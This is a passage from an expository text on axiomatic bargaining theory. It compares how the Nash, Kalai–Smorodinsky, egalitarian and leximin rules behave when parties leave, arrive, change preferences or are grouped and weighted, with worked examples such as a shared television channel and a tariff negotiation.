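The number of potential parties has to be unlimited because the straight stretch in step 1 can be arbitrarily short. If only three parties can ever exist, a rule could select (1/2, 1/2, 3/4) in T and in every rescaled or relabelled version of T, and the Nash outcome in all other problems. This rule is Pareto optimal, anonymous and scale invariant. It is also consistent, because when any one party leaves T with its share, the Nash outcome for the other two gives them the same shares as before. Lensberg uses a similar counterexample to show that his four axioms no longer single out the Nash solution when the number of potential parties is finite.

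Continuity excludes such a rule because its outcome jumps between T and problems almost identical to it. With at least three potential parties, the Nash solution is again the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, continuity and the pairwise form of consistency. Thomson replaces standard continuity with a weaker axiom that takes account of the smaller problems left after parties leave, and the Nash solution is still the only rule that qualifies. Three is the minimum because, with two potential parties, consistency imposes almost no restriction and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies the axioms.

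The bounded version is the relevant one for any real population, and continuity is a mild requirement there. Utilities for thousands of people will be estimates, and a rule whose outcome jumps when an estimate changes slightly would be hard to defend.

### Leximin and the truncated leximin rules

Leximin is also consistent. It is the only rule that satisfies Lensberg's four axioms when individual monotonicity replaces scale invariance, a result that also appears in Thomson and Lensberg's book on bargaining with a variable number of parties. Individual monotonicity here is Kalai's 1977 version, which requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows but the combinations available to the others stay the same.

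Leximin is consistent for much the same reason as the Nash solution. Parties whose utility is the same in two outcomes do not affect how leximin ranks those outcomes, so removing these parties leaves the ranking unchanged. Consistency therefore does not settle the choice between leximin and the Nash solution, which depends largely on whether one party's gain can be compared with another's.

Like relative leximin, leximin is not continuous. In the example where the parties can independently reach 1, 2 and 3, leximin selects (1, 2, 3). If the corners of the feasible set are rounded slightly, so that each party can always gain a little at the others' expense, it selects a point close to (1, 1, 1). Lensberg remarks that someone using the rule in a cost-benefit analysis might worry about the quality of the data.

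Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, drops Pareto optimality as well, since real negotiations often end inefficiently. Anonymity, individual monotonicity and consistency then characterise a family of rules. Each has a ceiling α and gives every party its leximin utility or α, whichever is smaller. In T, a ceiling of 0.6 gives (1/2, 1/2, 0.6), and a ceiling of 0.3 gives everyone 0.3. An infinite ceiling gives leximin itself, and a ceiling of zero always gives the disagreement point.

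The same ceiling has to apply to groups of every size. If all parties but one leave, consistency requires the last party to receive the same amount alone as it did in the whole group, so any limit the rule sets in one-party problems also applies to the whole group. Cutting utilities by a fixed percentage would violate consistency. Suppose a rule always gave each party half its leximin utility, and two parties divided one unit. Each would get 1/4, but after one left with its share, the other would face the remaining 3/4 alone and receive 3/8 instead of 1/4.

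The Nash solution is more robust in this respect. Without Pareto optimality, Lensberg's axioms allow only one other rule, which always selects disagreement, because any other fixed ceiling would depend on the unit of utility. Driesen also shows that this rule is the only one that satisfies anonymity, individual monotonicity, consistency and scale invariance. Any rule that ever produces an agreement must therefore violate at least one of the four, and relative leximin violates consistency.

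### Settled shares and remaining claims

Consistency is useful in large populations, where nobody can renegotiate everything at once. Lensberg's example is a society in which municipal electricity companies, universities, airlines and broadcasters each divide costs and benefits among their own clients. If a consistent rule produced the overall division, each body can apply the same rule to its own clients and find nothing to change. Under an inconsistent rule, some of them may want to undo a division that is fair for society as a whole. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so it matters that no pair has grounds to reopen the agreement. Serrano and Shimomura compare a consistent rule to a court whose judgments nobody can gain by appealing.

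This protects a good outcome once somebody has found it, but does not ensure that local bargaining will reach it. In T, pairs who bargain separately could settle at (1/2, 1/2, 3/4) and stay there. Lensberg likewise warns that decentralised decisions need not lead society to the outcome that is fair overall.

A more basic objection is that people who leave may still have a claim. Consistency assumes that they keep their shares even if the remaining parties never agree on anything. That is reasonable for a bricklayer who has been paid. In pure bargaining, however, one refusal cancels the whole agreement, and when the parties share a decision, the result still affects anyone who leaves the talks. A resident who is content with a limit on factory emissions benefits only as long as the factory and the other residents observe it, so her share is secure only if somebody enforces the limit after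 she leaves.

Windfalls that arrive after a party leaves raise a separate problem. Suppose three parties divide three units equally and one leaves with her unit. The other two then discover that they have three units to divide instead of two. The Nash solution for the pair gives them 1.5 units each, while dividing all four units among the original three would have given everyone 4/3. Consistency does not determine which division is right, because the resources changed after the agreement. An agreement meant to last would have to specify whether those who leave give up any share of future gains.

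Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can object on behalf of the parties who stay. In T, party 2 could have had a utility of 1 before party 3's share was fixed, which these supporters see as part of its claim to half. The smaller problem omits that information. Whether a solution is consistent therefore depends on how one defines the problem that remains after a party leaves. *A reduced game property for the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions* (Peters, Tijs and Zarzuelo, 1994) proposes a related property for two rules that fail the standard definition.

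## When new parties arrive: population monotonicity and guarantees

Consistency concerns parties who leave with their shares. When new parties arrive instead, some of the original parties must give up part of what they had already agreed on. In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, Thomson (1983) proposed that everybody should contribute if supporting an additional party takes sacrifices. The formal axiom, population monotonicity, requires that no original party end up with more when new parties arrive and resources do not grow.

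In *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of their book on bargaining with a variable number of parties, Thomson and Lensberg present the axiom as a form of solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone else's, so all the original parties share responsibility for meeting them, and none of them may end up better off as a result.

The bargaining model contains utilities but no resources, so the condition that "resources do not grow" has to be restated in terms of utilities. Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, requires that when the newcomers are held at zero utility, their disagreement level, the original parties have exactly the same utility combinations available as before. This condition holds when more people divide the same sum of money. It fails when newcomers bring their own resources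 or when their presence removes options, which can easily happen with shared decisions. For example, if an emissions limit would leave a new resident worse off than no agreement, her veto rules out that limit, and population monotonicity no longer applies. Thomson accepts that newcomers can change what is available to the others, but argues that we can still learn a good deal about the merits of different rules from the case where they don't.

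### Who gains from an arrival

The Nash solution is not population monotonic. The three-party set T, on which it was consistent, is a counterexample. Without party 3, parties 1 and 2 can reach any utilities that add up to at most 1, and the Nash solution gives them 1/2 each. When party 3 arrives, the Nash solution moves to (2/3, 1/3, 1), so party 1 gains 1/6 and party 2 loses 1/6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions leave parties 1 and 2 at 1/2 each and give 1/2 to party 3.

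This matters if the parties to a specification revise it whenever they admit another group. Under the Nash solution, party 1 has a reason to support admitting party 3 and party 2 has a reason to oppose it, whatever the merits of party 3's claim. An institution could shift the specification in its own favour by getting its allies admitted. A population monotonic rule removes that motive as long as the arrivals leave the original parties' options unchanged, but it also means that no original party ever gains by letting anyone in. If the current members control admission, they may keep out groups with good claims, so someone else probably has to decide who counts as a party.

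### Two characterisations

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies the axioms listed in the 1989 book: weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity. Thomson's 1983 paper uses anonymity instead of symmetry and the unqualified term "Pareto-optimality", which must mean the weak form if the feasible sets include cases like the town with the disputed plot.

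*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) reports that replacing scale invariance with contraction independence, while keeping the other four axioms, singles out the egalitarian solution. No rule can therefore satisfy all six axioms. Anyone who wants the four shared ones has to choose between a rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility and one whose outcome doesn't change when unselected options are removed.

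Both rules are population monotonic. Newcomers who bring no resources do not change the original parties' ideal utilities. The original group could already reach any common fraction of these utilities that the enlarged group can reach, so the fraction cannot rise when newcomers arrive. The same reasoning applies to the egalitarian solution's common gain.

Proving that no other rule qualifies for the Kalai–Smorodinsky list takes a construction similar to Lensberg's circle. For two parties, with anonymity among the axioms, the argument is short:

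1. Rescale the two-party problem S so that both ideal utilities are 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is then (α, α) for some α. A coin toss between the parties' best outcomes gives each at least 1/2, so α is at least 1/2.
2. Add a third party and arrange the three in a circle. Each party and its right-hand neighbour can choose any point of S if the remaining party gets 0. The three can also choose (α, α, α). Lotteries and free disposal complete the problem.
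3. Rotating the circle changes nothing, so anonymity gives all three the same utility. In S, the two parties cannot both exceed α, so any pair's utilities add up to at most 1 + α. This is no more than 3α, because α is at least 1/2. The three parties' utilities therefore never add up to more than 3α, and weak Pareto optimality gives each of them α.
4. Take the third party away. Parties 1 and 2 are left with exactly S, because the options of the other two pairs give them nothing that S does not already contain. By population monotonicity, neither had more with the third party present than it has in S, so each gets at least α in S.
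5. The two-party Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is Pareto optimal, so if both get at least α, both get exactly α.

For bigger groups, the circle must be larger, and the copies of S must be spread out so that no two share more than one party. Step 5 also needs continuity, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome may be only weakly Pareto optimal. When it is, we approximate the problem by others whose Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are Pareto optimal.

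### Solidarity and waste

Population monotonicity can also rule out gains that would harm no one. Suppose a factory and a farm share one unit of water and one unit of electricity. The factory uses a unit of both for each unit of output, the farm needs only water, and each party's utility equals its output. They split the water equally and get 1/2 each, which leaves half the electricity unused. Then a bakery and a workshop arrive that need only electricity.

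| Rule | Factory | Farm | Bakery | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leximin, relative leximin | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Nash | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Under the two population monotonic rules, the farm shares the factory's loss and a third of the water goes to waste. Leximin lets the farm use the water that the factory can no longer use. That harms nobody, but the farm gains from the newcomers' arrival, which the axiom prohibits.

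With four or more potential parties, no rule that treats interchangeable parties equally can satisfy both Pareto optimality and population monotonicity. Suppose a rule did. The factory, bakery and workshop on their own would get 1/3 each, so population monotonicity caps the factory at 1/3 when the farm joins them. Pareto optimality then gives the farm all the remaining water, at least 2/3. But the factory and farm on their own would get 1/2 each, so population monotonicity caps the farm at 1/2 when the bakery and workshop join, which is a contradiction.

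Giving up population monotonicity is more regrettable in some cases than in others. In T, the Nash solution leaves party 2 worse off so that party 1 can gain, which gives party 2 a real complaint about how the group accommodated party 3. Under leximin, the factory has a weaker complaint about the farm, because taking the extra water from the farm would not help the factory.

### How much an original party can lose

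Population monotonicity requires the original parties to share in any losses, but it doesn't limit how large those losses can be. Under the egalitarian solution, if the original parties have a utility of 1 each and the newcomer can never get more than 0.001, each original party falls to 0.001.

*Guarantee structures for problems of fair division* (Thomson and Lensberg, 1983) measures how well a rule limits the losses of m original parties when n more join them. A rule's guarantee is the smallest fraction of former utility that an original party can be left with, over all problems in which the newcomers bring no resources. The guarantee structure lists this fraction for every m and n. A group guarantee is the smallest possible average of the original parties' fractions over the same problems. It does not depend on the units of utility, because it averages fractions instead of adding utilities.

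For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the guarantee is 1/(n + 1). With all ideal utilities rescaled to 1, the old agreement gives each original party the same utility, λ. The enlarged group can hold a lottery between the old agreement and each newcomer's best outcome, with probabilities that give everyone λ/(1 + nλ). The solution gives everyone at least this much, so each original party keeps at least 1/(1 + nλ) of what it had. The worst case is λ = 1, where each original party had its ideal utility. The original parties all keep the same fraction, so the group guarantee is also 1/(n + 1).

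The Nash solution's guarantee takes a little more work. Rescale utilities so that each original party had 1, and write y₁, …, yₘ for what these parties have after the arrivals. As in Nash's proof, the old outcome can only have been the Nash solution if all the original options add up to at most m, so

y₁ + … + yₘ ≤ m.

The old agreement is also still available, with nothing for the newcomers. The same reasoning applied to the new outcome gives

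1/y₁ + … + 1/yₘ ≤ m + n.

The lowest value of y₁ that meets both conditions is

2 / (n + 2 + √(n² + 4n(1 − 1/m))).

The second condition also implies that the average of the yᵢ is at least m/(m + n), which is the group guarantee. Each of these bounds holds with equality in some problem. With two original parties and one newcomer, suppose the only agreements are (1, 1, 0) and (0.42, 1.58, 1), plus lotteries between them. The Nash solution is the first agreement for the original pair and the second for all three.

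| Original parties, arrivals | Individual guarantee: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Individual guarantee: Nash | Group guarantee: Kalai–Smorodinsky | Group guarantee: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 1,000, 1 | 0.500 | 0.382 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 10, 10 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 1,000, 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution thus protects individuals better than the Nash solution, which protects groups better. No weakly Pareto optimal, anonymous rule gives individuals a higher guarantee than Kalai–Smorodinsky or groups a higher guarantee than Nash. If one original party has to share a unit with n newcomers while the other original parties are unaffected, such a rule can leave it at most 1/(n + 1) of the unit. If m parties divide a fixed sum and n more join them, such a rule can leave the original parties at most m/(m + n)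 of their original shares.

The Nash solution's advantage in group guarantees, though, can be far larger than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's advantage in individual guarantees. The Nash individual guarantee is always at least 76 per cent of the Kalai–Smorodinsky one, and the gap closes as the number of arrivals grows. For group guarantees, suppose a thousand residents have a plan that suits all of them perfectly, and one newcomer wants something incompatible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a coin toss between the two, which halves every resident's expected gain. The Nash solution keeps the plan with probability 1,000/1,001, which protects the residents but leaves the newcomer almost nothing.

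Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one arrival can reduce a party's utility by half. The individual guarantee does not compound, however, so after a second arrival the party still has at least a third of its original utility, rather than a quarter.

*Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining with a Variable Number of Agents* pairs guarantees with "opportunities", which measure how much an original party can gain from arrivals. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, population monotonicity rules out any gain. Under the Nash solution, one arrival in a very large group can raise a member's utility to as much as 2.6 times its former level, so a member can have a strong incentive to recruit an ally.

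A rule can have a high guarantee because it gives parties less to begin with. Suppose parties 1 and 2 share one unit and party 3 can independently reach 1. Relative leximin gives them (1/2, 1/2, 1), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 1/2. A fourth party then arrives, which can get 1 if the others get nothing, or 0.4 if everyone gets 0.4. Both rules now give all four parties 0.4. Party 3 loses 60 per cent under relative leximin but only 20 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it started with 1/2 instead of 1. With a million original parties, all but one of them sharing the unit, a similar newcomer can reduce the remaining party's payoff from 1 to about a millionth under relative leximin.

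### Guarantees when claims are limited

The trade-off between individuals and groups disappears in claims problems, a simpler setting in which people claim more than an estate or a bankrupt firm can pay and nobody may receive more than their claim. *Wary of the worst* (Harless, 2017) studies these problems. The upper limits on the two guarantees are again 1/(n + 1) and m/(m + n), but the constrained equal awards rule reaches both. It pays everyone the same amount, or their full claim if that is smaller. Harless proves that it is the only consistent rule that responds continuously to changes in the estate and maximises group guarantees.

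Constrained equal awards can shift an existing loss onto a newcomer. Suppose one person claims 100 from an estate of 80 and so loses 20. A second person then arrives with a claim of 200 and adds 200 to the estate. The rule now awards them 100 and 180, so the newcomer bears the entire loss. Harless therefore adds dual guarantees, which ensure that the original claimants keep bearing part of any earlier loss. Among consistent rules, only the Talmud rule maximises both individual and dual guarantees. It divides awards equally until everyone has half their claim and then divides losses equally, which gives 90 and 190 here.

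Giving newcomers extra protection weakens the guarantee to the group already present. If ten people each claim 1 from an estate of 10 and an eleventh arrives with a claim of 11, constrained equal awards gives each of the eleven 10/11. The Talmud rule gives the original ten 1/2 each and the newcomer 5. These results don't carry over directly to bargaining, where one party's loss need not be another's gain, but they do show that the treatment of newcomers matters as well as the protection of those already present.

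### When a party's preferences change

A party's preferences can also change without anyone arriving or leaving. *The replacement principle in bargaining* (Chun, 2005) applies the replacement axiom to bargaining. The axiom requires that when some parties' preferences change and resources do not, the parties whose preferences stay the same either all gain or all lose.

The Nash solution fails this test in T. Suppose party 3's preferences change so that it gains only from an agreement that gives party 1 a third and party 2 two thirds. The Nash outcome moves from (2/3, 1/3, 1) to (1/3, 2/3, 1), so parties 1 and 2 swap payoffs because party 3's preferences changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions keep both at 1/2. Chun uses the replacement axiom to characterise these two solutions, and proves that no Pareto optimal rule satisfies both the axiom and symmetry. No Pareto optimal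 rule that gives every party a strict gain over disagreement satisfies the axiom either.

The factory and farm illustrate the clash with symmetry. If the bakery and workshop stopped needing electricity, the factory and farm would be interchangeable and get 1/2 each. When those two want electricity again, Pareto optimality still requires the factory and farm to use all the water between them, so they cannot both gain or both lose, and each must stay at 1/2. But if we start from a case where the farm no longer needs water, the same argument for the factory, bakery and workshop fixes the factory at 1/3 instead.

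For a specification, the replacement axiom covers a more routine event than the admission of a new party, because groups revise their views on risk all the time. Under a rule that violates the axiom, each revision can make some of the other groups better off and others worse off, even though their own views have not changed.

### Properties that conflict

None of the five rules below has every property.

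| Rule | Pareto optimal | Scale invariant | Population monotonic | Replacement | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | Weakly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximin | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Relative leximin | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

For rules that treat interchangeable parties equally, Pareto optimality conflicts with both population monotonicity and the replacement axiom. Consistency also conflicts with population monotonicity if the rule gives a party on its own the best option available to it. Lensberg showed that a consistent rule of this kind must be Pareto optimal, so it cannot be population monotonic, as the factory and farm example shows.

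The last conflict is a problem for any agreement that parties will leave and join over time. Under the Nash solution or leximin, members can leave without the rest having to renegotiate, but some members may gain when others arrive. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, no existing member gains when someone arrives without bringing resources, but a departure can give those who remain a reason to renegotiate.

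## Groups of different sizes: copies, weights and representatives

Population monotonicity and guarantees put no restriction on what newcomers want. But in a large population many people want much the same thing, so most new parties resemble existing ones. Thomson and Lensberg's chapter *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) studies this case. They took the idea from economists who, following Edgeworth in 1881, analysed large markets by adding copies of the existing traders. In bargaining, the question is whether a million people with the same interests should count as one party or as a million.

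Suppose a region with ten million residents wants to launch a public television channel. One million residents speak one language, nine million speak another, and nobody understands both. Each resident's utility is the share of airtime in their language, and without an agreement there is no channel. Everyone in the smaller group therefore has the same utility, x₁, and everyone in the larger group has utility x₂. The Pareto optimal agreements are those with x₁ + x₂ = 1.

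If each group sends one representative and the representatives count equally, the Nash solution maximises x₁ × x₂ and each language gets half the airtime. If all ten million residents are parties, the Nash solution maximises the product of ten million gains, of which one million equal x₁ and nine million equal x₂. The smaller group then gets 0.1 of the airtime and the larger group gets 0.9.

### Kalai's replication result

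Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved the general result behind this example. Take any two-party problem with disagreement point zero, and replace party 1 with p copies of itself and party 2 with q copies. The available agreements stay the same, and every copy of a party gets what that party would have got. The product of all the gains is therefore

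x₁^p × x₂^q.

Raising this product to the power 1/(p + q) does not change which outcome maximises it. The Nash solution of the enlarged problem is therefore the weighted Nash solution of the original one, with exponents p/(p + q) and q/(p + q). Whole numbers of copies produce every pair of rational exponents, and irrational exponents are limits of these.

Bargaining power is hard to observe, but Kalai's result gives the exponents a concrete meaning. An exponent of 0.9 produces the same outcome as nine identical people bargaining with one.

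Copying parties in this way does not change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, just as adding a second importer who shared the Union's tariff did not. Each language gets half the airtime, and would even if one of them had a single speaker. The egalitarian solution and leximin also choose equal airtime. The utilitarian rule gives all the airtime to the larger group, because each extra minute in that language benefits nine times as many people.

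In the tariff negotiation, the European Union counted as one party. If each of its 27 member states were a separate party with the same utility, 1 − t, the Nash tariff would fall from 1/3 to 1/55. The candidate's utility would drop from 0.58 to 0.13, although nobody's preferences would have changed. With the original two parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs differed by only 0.05, so who counts as a party can matter far more than which of these rules is used.

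### Copies who have to divide their share

Kalai's copies never compete with one another. Thomson, in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), considered copies who must divide whatever their group receives among themselves, in any way they can agree on. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, in *Replication invariance on NTU games* (2001), call Thomson's kind of replication "conflictual" and Kalai's "non-conflictual".

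Suppose the region creates a cash fund of one unit instead of a channel, and every resident values money in the same linear way. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each resident's ideal utility is that of receiving the whole fund, so everyone gets a ten-millionth of it. The smaller group gets 0.1 in total and the larger group gets 0.9. With one representative per group, each group would have got half. The solution therefore isn't invariant to copying when the copies have to divide the fund among themselves.

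The Nash solution selects the same agreement whether each member of a group receives the full gain x₁ or the members divide it equally. If each of the p members receives x₁, the product of their gains is x₁^p. If they divide x₁ equally, the product is (x₁/p)^p, which differs only by a constant factor and so doesn't affect the choice of agreement.

| Rule | One representative per group | All residents, sharing airtime | All residents, dividing money |
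|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Utilitarian | Any division | 0, 1 | Any division |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree in the last column only because the fund is a fixed sum. In the tariff example, suppose two importers have to divide the Union's utility of 1 − t. Either importer could get 1 if the other parties got nothing, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives all three parties the same utility, and the tariff falls from 0.38 to 0.17. The Nash tariff falls only from 0.33 to 0.20. With 27 importers, the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff is about 0.001 and the Nash tariff about 0.018. The number of importers therefore affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution more than the Nash solution when they have to divide the utility, although it has no effect on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when each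 importer gets the full 1 − t.

According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, Thomson's analysis shows that Kalai's version is adequate only for state-controlled economies, because it restricts people's behaviour too much for any other kind. That may be right for goods that people can divide and trade. But in any kind of economy, a broadcast or a limit on factory emissions reaches every member of a group undivided, and Kalai's version fits such decisions well. Many agreements combine shared and divisible goods, for example a safety rule that protects everyone and a budget for complying with it. Anyone applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to such a package has to work out which parts the members share, because the effect of group size depends on it.

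### Registering twice

If more copies mean a larger share, a party can gain by pretending to be several. Suppose two parties divide one unit under the Nash solution and get 1/2 each. If party 1 registers under two names, the solution maximises x₁² × x₂, and party 1's share rises to 2/3. With k names it gets k/(k + 1). Party 2 can do the same, and if both use nine names, they are back to 1/2 each. Kalai pointed out this weakness of the Nash solution.

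Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, whether party 1 gains from using an extra name depends on how the arbitrator treats that name. If both names stand for the same interest in a shared decision, party 1 still gets 1/2. If the arbitrator treats them as separate claimants to a sum of money, each of the three claimants gets 1/3, so party 1 gets 2/3 in total.

In a shared decision, a group can still exploit the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by claiming more varied interests than it has. Suppose the nine million speak two dialects that they all understand, but register them as separate languages. The solution then gives each of the three languages a third of the airtime, and the nine million can watch two thirds of the programmes. They must misreport their utilities to do this, whereas the Nash solution rewards duplicate names even when everyone reports truthfully.

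Markets are open to similar manipulation. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, examined the Walrasian rule, under which people trade at prices that balance supply and demand. In one example, two traders each start with 100 units of each of two goods, and a third starts with 140 of each. If all three trade, the first two together end up with 120 units of one good and 280 of the other. If one of the two stays out of the market and they pool their goods afterwards, they have more of both, 157.5 and 285. Thomson found that people can also gain by merging their goods before trading, or by splitting them with an outsider.

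A population register can prevent individuals from being listed twice. It helps less with institutions, because a company can set up as many subsidiaries as it likes, and a ministry may have agencies with good reasons to take part separately. An agreement among institutions that uses the Nash solution therefore needs a rule for which of them count as one party.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Merging, the reverse of splitting, reduces the share of the parties who do it. John Harsanyi observed that if three parties divide one unit equally, each gets 1/3, but if two of them appoint a joint negotiator who counts as one party, the pair gets 1/2, or 1/4 each. The result became known as the joint-bargaining paradox, because workers and firms normally join forces to strengthen their position.

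In pure bargaining, parties who merge replace several vetoes with one. If m of n parties merge, their combined share falls from m/n to 1/(n − m + 1). In the region with the cash fund, if the nine million form a union that counts as one party while the other million residents stay separate, the nine million's combined share drops from 0.9 to about a millionth. If the other million also unite, each side gets half, so the other million do best by staying separate.

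Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, extend the Nash solution to bargaining between groups. They treat a group as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, write the rule as maximising the product of the terms

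(xᵢ − dᵢ)^(1/cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of people in party i's group. The exponents within each group add up to one, so every group has the same total weight whatever its size. In the television example, a member of the smaller group has an exponent of one millionth, a member of the larger group has one nine-millionth, and each language gets half the airtime.

One of the axioms that Chae and Heidhues use to characterise their rule applies to groups of interchangeable members. It requires that nobody's outcome change if such a group sends one member to bargain on its behalf and everyone in the group receives what that member receives. The ordinary Nash solution applied to all individuals violates this axiom, since a group of nine million would lose most of its airtime by sending one delegate. The group solution satisfies it, so an existing group gains nothing by registering extra members.

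Forming a group still reduces its members' shares. If parties 1 and 2 are a group and party 3 is on its own, their exponents are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and they get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of a fixed sum. Chae and Heidhues accept this. They reply to the paradox that merging is unprofitable in pure bargaining but can be profitable in other settings, where some agreements don't need everyone's consent.

The leading case in Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* is cable operators who negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets. Merging the two operators can increase their bargaining power. Suppose, for example, that in each of two cities an operator and a broadcaster divide one unit of profit. The operator's utility is the square root of its income, and the broadcaster's utility equals its income. The Nash solution gives each operator a third. If the operators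 merge and share their income equally, the merged company keeps its income from one city even if talks fail in the other. It therefore has less to lose in each negotiation, and if each city's negotiators take the other deal as given, its share rises to 0.46 in both cities.

Bergantiños and colleagues show that five other solutions, which game theorists had proposed for groups in more general games, all coincide with the group solution in pure bargaining. This agreement gives less support for weighting groups equally than it seems to. One of their characterisations uses an axiom that requires all groups to receive the same total when they divide a fixed sum. Residents of the larger group could reasonably reject that axiom, because it assumes the equal weighting they dispute.

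The group solution also gives groups, instead of people, an incentive to split. If the nine million register as nine groups of a million each, their language gets 0.9 of the airtime again. An arbitrator who uses this solution has to decide what counts as a separate group, but does not have to count people.

### What a representative's weight should reflect

Large groups usually bargain through representatives. Applying the weighted Nash solution then requires a way to set each representative's exponent, or weight. In the television example, a group's share of the airtime equals its share of the total weight.

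Weighting by population gives 0.1 and 0.9. Kalai's result shows that this reproduces the Nash solution among all the residents if the members of each group have the same interests. The weighting rests on the judgement that each person's proportional gain should count equally.

Weighting by the square root of population gives weights of 1,000 and 3,000, or 0.25 and 0.75 of the airtime. Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946 to give citizens equal influence over votes taken by representatives. If everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one person's vote decides the majority within a group of n people shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To compensate, the representative's influence must grow in proportion to √n.

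Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, reach similar weights with a different aim. They look for the voting rule that maximises the expected total utility of all citizens when representatives choose between the status quo and a proposed change. If a representative votes yes for a country where 62 per cent favour the change and 38 per cent oppose it, the net support behind that vote is 24 per cent of the population. Assuming that everyone cares equally strongly, the best weight for a country is its expected net support in numbers of people.

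Their smallest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third with three. All five citizens form their views independently, and each gains 1 if their preferred option wins and loses 1 otherwise. If weights are proportional to population, the third country decides every vote, and expected total utility is 1.5. With one vote per country, it is 1.75. The large country's representative often speaks for only two citizens against one, so a weight of three overstates the country's net support for the option.

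Barberà and Jackson relate weights to population by dividing each country into blocks whose members always agree. Each block forms its view independently of the others. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population. If all blocks have the same size, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights grow roughly with the square root of population.

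For groups of one million and nine million, the weights depend heavily on block size. If every person is a separate block, the expected net support is about 800 people in the smaller group and 2,400 in the larger one, the square-root ratio of 1 to 3. If a block contains a million people, the groups have one block and nine blocks, so the weights are 1 and 2.46 and the shares are 0.29 and 0.71. If each group is a single block, as the two language groups are on airtime, the ratio is 1 to 9. Square-root weights would be a poor choice for the television channel, but might suit decisions that divide opinion within each language group.

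Barberà and Jackson compared these weights with two plans for the European Union's Council of Ministers. With blocks of a million people, their equal-block weights accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the Nice Treaty's voting weights, while population accounted for 81 per cent. The draft constitution of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. They concluded that which plan is better depends on how opinions cluster within countries. They suspected that countries fall between the two models, since even Luxembourg has more than one block, but probably fewer than the largest members.

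Barberà and Jackson derived these weights to maximize total utility, the utilitarian objective, in yes-or-no votes. In a simple majority vote between the two language groups, weights of 1 and 3 have the same effect as weights of 1 and 9, because the larger group wins either way, but as exponents in the Nash solution they lead to quite different divisions of airtime. Using the square root in bargaining therefore requires a separate argument.

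Some institutions mix equal and proportional weights. As *On the democratic weights of nations* (2017) notes, each state in the US Electoral College has two votes plus a number proportional to its population. A similar rule that gave each language group two votes plus one per million speakers would produce weights of 3 and 11, or about 0.21 and 0.79 of the airtime.

### Weights from a voting rule

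The weights can also come from a committee's voting rule. In *Bargaining in committees as an extension of Nash's bargaining theory*, Laruelle and Valenciano study a committee that seeks consensus even though some majority could enforce an agreement without the rest. They adapt Nash's axioms to this setting and add that a member whose vote can never matter gets only the disagreement utility. Every solution that meets these conditions is a weighted Nash solution whose exponents depend on the voting rule.

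One further axiom makes each exponent equal to the member's Shapley–Shubik index. If members join a coalition one at a time in random order, a member's index is the probability that their arrival turns the coalition from losing to winning. Without this axiom, several other measures of voting power would also qualify. *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) also derives the exponents from a model of successive offers, where they are the members' chances of making the next proposal.

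Under unanimity, every member is equally likely to complete the winning coalition, so the exponents are equal and the result is the ordinary Nash solution, which gives each of the two language groups half the airtime. If the representatives cast votes in proportion to population and a simple majority suffices, the larger group can win alone. Its index is then 1 and the smaller group's is 0, so the larger group gets all the airtime.

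| Basis of the weights | Assumption | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Members of a group have the same interests, and each person counts equally | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Square root of population | Members form their views independently | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Voting power under unanimity | Each group can block an agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Voting power under a population-weighted majority | The larger group can enforce an agreement alone | 0 | 1 |

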